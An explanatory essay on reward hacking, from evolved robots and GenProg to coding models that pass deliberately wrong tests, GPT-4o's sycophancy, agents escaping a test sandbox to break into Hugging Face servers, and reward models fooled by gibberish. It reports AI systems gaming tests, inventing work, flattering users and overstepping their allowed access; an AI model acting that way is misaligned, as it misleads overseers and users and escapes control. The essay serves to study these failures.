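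Anyone who spent an hour asking what else moves a body sideways would probably have thought of falling, but a later case is a reason to doubt how much an hour would achieve. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but some produced a tall tower that didn't move. To fix this, he changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. A tower that stood still now scored nothing, but the new objective left a similar loophole open. Some creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. They were long poles with a heavy head, and they kicked off, fell head first, and swung their foot into the air.

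GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. They expected a program that sorts, but GenProg produced one that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

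An experienced tester would very likely have found this within the hour, because an empty list is one of the first things testers try. A second GenProg result was harder to foresee. The objective compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and every other program in its generation. To predict this, a tester would have had to consider that a candidate program could change the answer files.

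Engineers still leave out such conditions. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. The scoring code didn't check whether programs stayed within the limit, and the search twice produced high scores that depended on this omission.

### Errors in the simulator

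In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets how hard the brakes press on the drums. The objective rewarded a quick, smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

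The evolved software braked with forces that would have wrecked a real plane and were too large for the simulator to store. A number that is too large can roll over to zero, as when a counter with a maximum of 65,535 returns to 0 at the next count. The simulator sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, which meant no stress and earned a perfect score.

Testing the simulator with extreme values for an hour would probably have revealed this error, whereas thinking about aircraft for that long probably would not have, and such testing is already a small experiment.

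Nick Cheney and colleagues found a stranger error when they evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with few cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so their feet could sink into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed the feet out again, which gave the robots extra energy, and they moved by vibrating. The team increased the damping, set a minimum robot size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps. Someone who thought about the simulator for an hour would probably have missed this error, because the larger time steps and the rule that pushed feet out of the ground each look harmless alone.

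Running the search on real equipment avoids simulator errors but gives the optimizer more options. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved circuits on a board of switches and transistors to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They had removed the capacitors, which usually set the frequency, to force an unusual solution. One circuit scored almost perfectly but did not generate the signal itself. It worked as a radio receiver, using tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

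The scoring used only two milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the intended frequency, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to score well. The objective also rewarded strong signals even if they were only noise, and it didn't require the circuit to generate its own signal. A longer sample is an obvious precaution that an hour of thought might have produced, but predicting that the circuit would become a radio would have been harder.

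### Good solutions nobody had imagined

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. They first used a simulator to evolve many different gaits, so that a damaged robot could try a few and find one that still worked. The algorithm searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed the robot could not walk without any foot touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

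The team wanted a variety of gaits, and one that needs no feet could be useful to a robot with broken ones, so this result wasn't a failure. The team could probably have predicted it with an hour's thought, because the robot has only a few other parts to stand on. Dharna and colleagues report that another team, which published its work on a simulated humanoid in 2024, also wrongly thought that zero foot contact made no sense. When that team removed the rule that ended a trial after a fall, the humanoid dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips.

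In another experiment, researchers evolved small programs to follow a trail of nutrients. Programs gained points for covering more of the trail and lost some for stepping off it. Their sensors couldn't detect the end of the trail, so the researchers reasoned that the best possible program would take one step too many and incur a small penalty. But one run produced a program that got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end. The researchers had explicitly claimed a maximum score, and it was too low. They might have corrected it within an hour if someone had asked how a program could stop in the right place without sensing the end.

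Some surprises resembled the behavior of living things. In 1990 Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that compete for memory and processor time. Tierra has no written objective, so the programs that copy themselves most successfully spread. Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but the first run that didn't crash produced parasites, programs that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. Shorter programs have less to copy, so they need less processor time to reproduce. Other programs then evolved resistance, and some took processor time from the parasites.

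Given an hour to think, a biologist could probably have predicted parasites, since viruses work in much the same way, but few would have predicted them on the first run. Cheney's soft robots also came to resemble animals. Some evolved opposing groups of muscle and crawled like inchworms, while others used stiff, bone-like material to support long legs and galloped. Known animals may therefore help predict what will evolve in worlds with similar physical limits.

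Researchers' dislike of a solution can't explain why they overlooked a step counter or a robot that walked on its elbows, so how strange a solution is probably matters too. Readers can't tell from the collection whether people more often miss solutions they dislike or solutions they find strange, because the organizers asked for surprises and chose the ones they liked best.

### What spreads besides a high score

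Turner's warning about maxima also applies to evolutionary algorithms. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, so that the robot keeps correcting its course, but many of their robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny share. A random search is therefore much more likely to find spinning. Spinning also worked better at high speed and got stuck in corners less often, but it would have been a likely result even without these advantages.

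Evolution can also favor traits that don't improve a program's score. Evolved programs tend to fill up with junk code that does nothing. Suppose two programs have the same score and the same 10 vital instructions, but one has 10 junk instructions and the other has 90. If every copy has one random change, the change hits a vital instruction in half of the first program's copies and in a tenth of the second's. The second program leaves 1.8 times as many undamaged copies, so it spreads. A forecaster who knew the objective perfectly would still miss this without considering how the algorithm makes copies.

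### A routine search for loopholes

Google DeepMind has tried something close to a deliberate search for loopholes. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Before a long run, the mathematicians could test the scoring code on a small scale, and a language model checked their setup against a list of known loopholes.

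The check for loopholes caught many common problems, but reward hacking was still common in later runs. One mathematician found that a program had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The check was clearly worth doing, since a full run could take days, but a list of known loopholes mainly helps against failures someone has already seen. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many loopholes the check caught or missed, and they didn't compare it with an hour of thought by a skeptical expert.

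### How often do predictions fail?

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common, but their method can't establish this. They asked for surprises, so nobody reported results that matched expectations, and from the 90 replies they picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many experiments those replies came out of. They would account for 9% of 1,000 experiments, but only 0.09% of 100,000.

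The sequel has the same problem. In their call for anecdotes, Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behavior could seem unsafe. They also approached researchers they thought might have a story. Their 26 cases are further evidence that surprises occur in many kinds of AI, but they don't show how often.

The true rate could also be higher than the collections suggest. Researchers usually fix the objective, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, because the surprise had nothing to do with their question. Lehman and colleagues give this as a reason so few of the stories had appeared in print. Some failures also go unnoticed, since people are more likely to investigate a score that looks too good than one that looks about right.

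A systematic check of GenProg's repairs found a worse problem than the collection's anecdotes suggest. The collection describes GenProg as often successful and says that better tests eventually led to properly repaired programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar tools. Most failed even the tests they had supposedly passed, because of errors in the scoring setup, and the overwhelming majority were incorrect. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019), most of the repairs that did pass amounted to deleting a function of the program. A tool that could only delete functions produced at least as many correct repairs as the other three. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided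 Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) recounts that when Qi, Long and colleagues added tests to expose the errors, GenProg found no repairs.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited 600 logged runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. Three of the five scoring programs accepted solutions that skipped most of the task. On a task to schedule 300 database transactions, the winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them.

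On the same task, all 40 winners from one of the search methods scheduled every transaction. All three methods used the same objective, scoring code and language model, so someone who had spotted the loophole would still have been wrong to predict that every method would exploit it. Five tasks is also a very small sample. Three had faulty scoring programs, but even if the tasks were chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

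Neither audit measured how often people's predictions fail, because nobody had recorded the predictions. Qi's count comes fairly close to measuring this, since publishing a repair implies a belief that it works. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. That would help, but it relies on memory, and a person who never made a definite prediction can't say whether it was wrong.

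To measure how often intuition fails, researchers would need to write down a forecast before every run, including the runs they expect to go well. Each forecast would state whether the winning solution will do the intended task and, if not, what kind of failure to expect. Somebody who hasn't seen the forecasts would then inspect every winning solution, including those with ordinary scores. If 20 of 200 independent runs contradicted their forecasts, the failure rate would be about 10%, with a plausible range of 6% to 14%. Forecasters could also make predictions after an hour of looking for loopholes, to measure how much that hour helps. AlphaEvolve's logs already include each experiment's objective, scoring code and results, so they mainly lack the user's prediction. However, many of the 2,300 experiments were repeated attempts at the same problem, so they would count as far fewer independent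 tests.

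## Reward hacking, foreseen and unforeseen

People rarely write down a forecast before they run an optimizer, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues published a useful set of forecasts in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described how badly chosen objectives could lead machine-learning systems astray, mostly using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. We can now compare their forecasts with ten years of later cases to see whether they foresaw only that something would go wrong, or also the kind of failure, or even its exact form.

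### The forecasts of 2016

These are the main failures that Amodei and colleagues traced to a faulty objective:

- A robot that gets reward when it sees no mess closes its eyes, or covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- A robot that gets reward for cleaning up makes new messes to clean.
- A robot that gets reward for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain.
- A robot that gets reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase that stands in the way.
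- An agent exploits a bug in the code that calculates its reward, or tampers with the sensor that records its score.
- A neural network that supplies the reward gives extremely high scores to some odd input, and the agent finds it.
- Developers train a robot on a cheap question, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, and the robot neglects what the user would notice after a few hours of careful inspection.

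The team drew partly on earlier cases, including the evolved circuit that worked as a radio and advertising software that showed popular ads in larger type, which made them even more popular. But the team didn't predict when or how often such problems would occur, and allowed that simple systems might not have them at all, so it's hard to say what result would have counted against the forecasts.

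*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these worries into small test environments. Two standard learning algorithms scored well on the reward they received but failed the tests in which that reward was flawed. The designers had expected this, since the algorithms had no mechanism for dealing with such flaws. The result supports the designers' reasoning, but they had built in the flaws themselves, so a better test is an environment with a flaw nobody expected.

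### A boat that never finished the race

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, encountered such a case when he and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners. In this computer game, boats race around a course and gain extra points by hitting targets along the way. The agent's objective was the game's score. The team assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

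*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was still 20% higher on average than that of human players.

A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 100 points each and takes two minutes to complete, so a good racer earns 4,000 points. If the three targets in the lagoon return every eight seconds, the boat can hit each of them 15 times in two minutes and earn 4,500. If they return every ten seconds, it earns only 3,600. A forecaster therefore has to know the layout of the course and the timing of the targets as well as the scoring rule.

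DeepMind (2020) describes going in circles as the optimal policy under this reward. OpenAI's result shows only that circling scores higher than finishing the course normally, but that is enough to refute the team's expectation.

Anyone who asked whether the boat could earn the same points twice would probably have spotted the problem. The robot that makes messes so that it can clean them is an example of the same failure. People knew about this kind of failure, but apparently nobody looked for it in the boat game.

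### A model that wrote about weddings

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, had a similar experience with a language model. Dharna and colleagues retell how his team at OpenAI trained a GPT model against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever the story was about, the model steered it to a wedding party, though one would naturally expect it just to give each story a cheerful turn. It usually found a plausible transition, but at least once it ended the story, inserted a section break and started a new one about a wedding. The reported tests used only openings from fiction, so it's unclear whether the model would have done the same with other kinds of text, such as a legal contract.

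Christiano's explanation is that the reward model was a weak judge of sentiment and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Even a slight preference can dominate the output if the optimizer is unconstrained. When training includes a penalty, an answer's probability grows in proportion to e^(score/β). Suppose a wedding scores 0.99 and a family reunion 0.95. With β at 0.1, the difference multiplies the wedding's relative odds by about 1.5, which readers would hardly notice. With β at 0.004, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

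This case fits neither of the proposed blind spots very well, since people don't dislike weddings or find them strange. They would have failed to predict the monotony. A human writer told to be cheerful moves between weddings, holidays and reunions, but an optimizer gains nothing from variety unless its objective rewards it.

The 2016 team foresaw this kind of failure when they warned that a learned reward might be far too high in some direction. They would have had to examine this particular reward model to predict that it would favor weddings.

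### Programs that pass the tests

Language models that write code sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. To measure this, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, took programming problems from a public benchmark and changed one test in each to expect a wrong answer. A model had three attempts, and after each failure it saw what the tests expected.

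A correct program fails the altered test, so a model that passes every test must have written code that departs from the problem statement, for instance by treating one input as a special case. The better response is to submit a correct program or report the faulty test. In the default version, the model could end the session and explain why.

The team built eight settings altogether, five of which don't involve coding:

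| Setting | What counts as gaming the objective |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the conversation more often when the customer is hostile |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary for an article whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
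| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, known score | Picking a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, action | Picking a bad action because it brings a high reward |

Every leading model the team tested gamed the objective at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Averaged across models, rates were highest for easy coding problems, multiple choice with a known score, and sales. These models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

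The team also compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its objectives more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings, which would turn a rate of 5% into about 20%, and 43% in the other settings, which would turn 5% into about 7%. Greater competence may explain part of this, because some of the earlier models struggled to make any progress on tasks such as data entry, and a model has to make some progress before it can cheat.

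The effect of extra thinking time on these rates would have been hard to guess, because a model that thinks for longer might drop a bad first plan or might find a loophole it would otherwise have missed. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed their objectives more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed their objectives at least as often with no reasoning as at either level.

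Some of the settings are open to dispute. In the sales task, the model is told that reaching the quota is its top priority and that it should "avoid" discounts over 10%. The one valid sale leaves it about $15,000 short. If it then records a sale with a 21% discount, it could have misjudged a vague rule. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that such ambiguities may remain, but point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate of reward hacking, so the intended behavior can't have been too obscure.

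There is less evidence about reward hacking in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking "weakly plausible" based on two studies, and they consider it unconfirmed that the behavior emerges under natural conditions. They also note that their selection probably favored studies with striking results.

None of the 2016 forecasts mentions a program that passes its tests without doing what they were meant to check. But GenProg, a program-repair system, had already passed a test for sorted numbers by returning an empty list. Someone who knew that case could have predicted almost exactly what coding models would do, which suggests that remembering past failures can help more with prediction than trying to imagine new ones.

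### Other matches, and a miss

Several first-hand accounts in the collection by Dharna and colleagues also resemble the forecasts. The closest match comes from StarCraft II, a war game in which a team of agents was rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, recalls that the agents held off killing these enemies, let their shields recover and damaged them again. If a unit has 100 points of health and 100 of shield, killing it at once earns 200 points, while stripping the shield five times before the kill earns 600. This is the same behavior as that of the forecast robot that makes messes so it can clean them, except that the agents didn't create the enemies.

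A stranger case occurred in NetHack, a dungeon game. Researchers wanted an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Their agent appeared to succeed 40% of the time, which was unprecedented. When they watched it play, they found that it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then kept changing their appearance, and the game's reward code counted a success when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. Amodei and colleagues had discussed agents that distort their own perception to get reward, and had proposed building environments where they could do so naturally. NetHack turned out to be an unplanned example of such an environment.

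In a third case, this time on real equipment, researchers trained a controller to hold hot plasma steady inside a fusion reactor. It did so for two seconds, which impressed the physicists. But it used magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, and this strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again. The controller's objective left out wear on the reactor, just as the robot's objective left out the vase.

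| Forecast in 2016 | Later result | How close |
|---|---|---|
| The robot makes messes to clean | StarCraft agents let enemy shields recover | Nearly the exact form |
| The robot closes its eyes | A NetHack agent hallucinates its goal | The kind |
| The robot covers up a mess | A robot hand blocks the camera so that it seems to hold an object | The kind, and fairly close in form |
| The robot knocks over a vase | A controller strains a fusion reactor | The kind |
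| A learned reward is far too high somewhere | A language model writes about weddings | The kind |
| The agent tampers with its reward | Claude did so in a tiny share of trials in an Anthropic experiment | The kind, but rarely |

This record is good, but the method overstates the forecasters' accuracy. The categories are broad enough to cover most ways an objective can fail. The collection also consists of surprises, so we can't tell from it how many objectives worked as intended.

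Amodei and colleagues suggested training different parts of a system on different objectives and using them to check each other. A method called PAIRED has a similar structure. One network, the adversary, sets tasks for two agents and gets reward for the gap between their scores. This should lead it to set tasks that are possible but that the weaker agent hasn't yet learned to solve.

When researchers tried this on a simulated robot, the adversary apparently learned to tell the two agents apart. It made the task easy for one and pushed much harder against the other, which widened the gap between them without teaching either agent anything. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished them. The 2016 team had cautioned that the checking part would need to be more powerful than the part it checks, but they didn't foresee that two parts might in effect collude.

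### Smiles and a flattering chatbot

Of the forecasts, the one about a user who seems happy most closely resembles an event that affected many people. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. The company wanted a more helpful model, but the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode says the model endorsed harmful statements.

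The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model favor flattery. As an invented example, suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. At first, ratings make up 20% of the total. One change raises that share to 30%, and another uses memory to make the flattery more personal, so that users rate it 10. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 7.1.

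| Version | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| More weight on ratings | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| More personal flattery | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Both changes | 7.1 | 7.2 |

Tests of either change by itself would find that honesty still wins. Only the combination reverses the order, and then training pushes towards flattery.

In the old argument about a machine that maximizes smiles, Yudkowsky was right that a system could win people's approval without doing them good. He also said that a weak machine would look like a success, and OpenAI's update did. Its results on the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

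Yudkowsky was wrong about the form the failure would take, at least in a system as weak as GPT-4o. He expected the trouble to come later, from a machine that could use nanotechnology to make smiles without pleasing anyone. GPT-4o's flattery did please people, and that was already a problem. But Yudkowsky was writing about a superhuman machine, and a 2025 chatbot can't test what such a machine would do with nanotechnology.

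The 2016 forecast in *Concrete Problems* was much closer. Its example was a robot in an office, and it contrasted how happy a user seems at first glance with how happy they would be after hours of inspection. OpenAI described the same failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

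The episode counts against the idea that experiments always beat intuition. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because the metrics were good. The trial with users relied on ratings, preferences and usage, which are closely related to the signal that had caused the problem. An experiment that measures approval can't reveal a gap between approval and benefit. The testers had also spent time talking to the model, so their intuition was based partly on observation.

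OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. They had research projects on related problems, but no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass before release.

### Are these failures easy to patch?

One common defense is that reward hacks are ordinary bugs, which developers notice and fix. Amodei and colleagues granted this for the simple systems of 2016, and many later cases support it. An agent playing Pokémon got reward for seeing new screens, so it stood watching animated water and flowers instead of exploring. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent moved on. When the fusion team took away the controller's auxiliary coils, it learned to do the job without them. Even the GPT-4o update lasted only a few days before OpenAI rolled it back.

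Fixing one hack leaves the others in place. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders first won by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The designers enclosed the playing area and penalized leaving it. The seekers later learned to exploit an oversight in the physics to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls.

Stronger optimizers also find hacks that weaker ones missed. Earlier agents had played the same NetHack task without discovering the hallucination trick. Suppose an environment has 50 loopholes and a weak search has a 2% chance of finding each one. It will find about one, which the designers fix. A stronger search with a 20% chance of finding each loophole will then find about ten of the remaining 49. If the designers saw no more hacks after the first fix, that told them very little about what a stronger search would find.

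A more alarming example came from a 2026 test of hacking skills. Two OpenAI models spent much of their effort escaping the isolated test environment instead of solving the problem. They found an unknown flaw in other software, reached the internet, and got the solutions by breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A weaker model would have had the same incentive but couldn't have done it.

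Instructions reduce reward hacking up to a point. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%. Explicitly banning the relevant tricks brought the rate of reward hacking in the sales setting close to zero. Neither measure worked as well for coding. The bans were unusually specific, the team adds, because it had designed the loopholes, and developers of real products can't forbid a trick they haven't thought of.

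Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that patches can't be enough, because any score compresses many things people care about into one number. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and an invented one, can then earn the same score, and the optimizer moves toward whichever is easier to produce. They sort hacks into four levels: padding an answer with features that raters like, faking the reasoning, manipulating the judge, and altering the tests or tools. They say models move up these levels as they become more capable.

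The argument about compression is convincing, but the ladder is less so. GenProg, a simple evolutionary program with no understanding, deleted the files that held the correct answers, an act that belongs at the ladder's top level.

Greater ability can even make an agent less likely to hack its reward. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, where a player gathers materials and crafts better and better tools. A glitch let an agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward code counted this as a success. An agent first trained on all kinds of human play learned to exploit the glitch, but one first trained on the opening minutes of human games, when players practice basic crafting, did not. A fake crafting table can't be used to make a pickaxe, so an agent that can reach the later rewards earns less overall if it fakes the early items. Writing a program that games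 its tests has no such drawback when it earns the same reward as an honest solution and nothing later depends on whether the program works.

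## The answers a reward model scores highest

A reward model, the network that scores a chatbot's answers, is easier to check than Yudkowsky's prediction about molecular smiley faces. Researchers can score every possible answer if the answers are short enough, but nobody can list and score every way to produce smiles. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible short answer with ten open reward models and found the true maximum of each.

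Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a fragment of computer code, an emoji or a run of spaces. Each of the ten reward models was based on a language model from either Google's Gemma 2 family, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000. The team asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

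The method is practical only for answers of one token. These are the times for the larger vocabulary if a computer scores 1,000 answers per second:

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 256,000 | about 4 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 66 billion | about 2 years |
| 3 tokens | 17 quadrillion | about 530,000 years |

### One-word answers

The table shows the top-scoring words for two small reward models from the same developer. Many words occur several times in a vocabulary, with different capitals or a space in front, but the table lists each word only once. The two models use different scales, so only the order of the words can be compared.

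| Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Score | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

Most people would probably guess "love" as the top answer, and eight of the ten reward models scored a form of that word highest. The other two scored "LIFE" and "freedom" highest. A stranger result is "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own.

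Random noise doesn't explain why these tokens won. For the Gemma-based model in the table, "LOVE" scores about seven standard deviations above the average token, whereas the highest of 256,000 random draws from a bell curve would typically be about 4.5 above the mean. All ten models gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones, and those few were mostly sensible answers.

The highest-scoring answer to this question is about as ordinary as it could be. But nobody recorded a prediction beforehand, and the question has an unusually obvious answer. Some answers just below the top were also odd. One Llama-based model ranked the end-of-text marker second, and its top 20 included three fragments of programming code, such as "InterruptedException".

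### What was harder to guess

One developer trained both models in the table on the same preference data, yet one model scored "LOVE" highest and the other "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced this difference to the language models they were built on, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tried 54 wordings of the question on the same ten reward models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models included five words about relationships, such as "love" and "harmony", and none about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "opportunity". The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about individual goals.

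The same pattern appears in Gemma and Llama before they are trained as reward models. The team also trained its own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again. Someone who had read every comparison in the training data would therefore still have missed it.

The wording of the question also sometimes affects the scores. Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference. Changing it to "worst" did not fully reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, while "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. When the question was positive, most of the models separated good words from each other more finely than bad ones. Only five of the ten showed the reverse pattern for "worst", so that part of the finding is weaker.

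Christian and colleagues also found that common words tend to get higher scores. All ten models showed this effect when the question asked for the best thing, but common English words also tend to be positive. After the team adjusted for how positive each word is, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst", so the bias seems real, but its size depends on the question.

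The most troubling result concerns social groups. The Llama-based model in the table ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its vocabulary, below "jihadists". The team suspects that the names of minority groups appear mostly in the training data's rejected answers, because those answers were often hateful, so the reward model learned to penalize the names themselves. Several models also gave such names very low scores as answers to the "worst" question, which supports this explanation, since a model that rated the groups as bad would probably score them high there. A chatbot trained on these scores might avoid mentioning the groups at all.

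To compare the reward models with people, the team used EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two things and choose the one they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices covering 7,530 items, though they don't represent the public. On average, a reward model and the volunteers put about 65% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.29). Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

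Five of the reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first among the 7,530 items. Few people would have guessed the top answers of two others. One was "Sports bra", which the volunteers had ranked 2,167th, and the other was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics that they had ranked 3,997th.

### Longer answers

For longer answers, the team couldn't try every possible answer, so their program starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The program can get stuck, so the answers it finds score high but may not be the highest-scoring ones.

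The team ran the search on the Gemma-based model in the table. With three tokens, "LIFE" and "LOVE" with asterisks, which mark bold type, scored 9.4 and 9.0, about twice the score of plain "LOVE". When the team dropped the request for one word and allowed around 20 tokens, one search reached 9.7 with a string that included "authentic Love" and "Keep it imperfections beautiful". A person could have predicted the topic of this answer but probably not its wording. Most of the increase had already come with the third token, although the three-token and 20-token scores are hard to compare because the question changed.

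Much longer texts can score highly with no recognizable topic at all. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to find meaningless text that reward models score highly. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They allowed up to 2,048 tokens and ran two versions of the search against each of two reward models. These are average scores over 100 prompts:

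| Answers | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5's reference answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Gibberish, version A | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish, version B | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The Llama-based model scored all 800 texts from version B higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.6, while a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, that gap implies odds of about 500,000 to 1 in favor of a person choosing the jumble over the story.

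The result refutes a forecast that the maximum would look like a very good GPT-5 answer, unless some sensible answer scores far higher than GPT-5's. It doesn't show that 43.8 is the maximum. It also doesn't show that an optimizer free to write anything would produce gibberish, because the team set up its search to produce gibberish.

### Length, distance or search

Intuition works for the single words, which come from a small option set, and fails for the long texts, which come from a large one, but the size of the set may not be the reason. The texts are also longer and unlike anything in the training data, and a stronger search produced them.

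Length alone can't explain the high scores, because random texts of 2,048 tokens scored below zero. Zhang and colleagues also truncated the gibberish from version A and scored what remained. The first 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 averaged over 30. This is weaker evidence that length is necessary than it looks, because the search had optimized the complete texts, not their beginnings. The jump might also come from something in the last 256 tokens. Cutting tokens from the start instead would help show whether it does.

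Short texts can also exploit a grader. In the mathematics tests by Tiwari and colleagues, a single opening sentence with no mathematics received a perfect reward.

Distance from the training data doesn't explain the high scores by itself either. Random tokens are about as far from normal answers as text can get, yet they scored badly, as did most single fragments of code. Distance probably matters indirectly. When a kind of text almost never appears in the training data, as in Fluri's example of harmful answers full of cat emojis, nothing corrects a score that is far too high.

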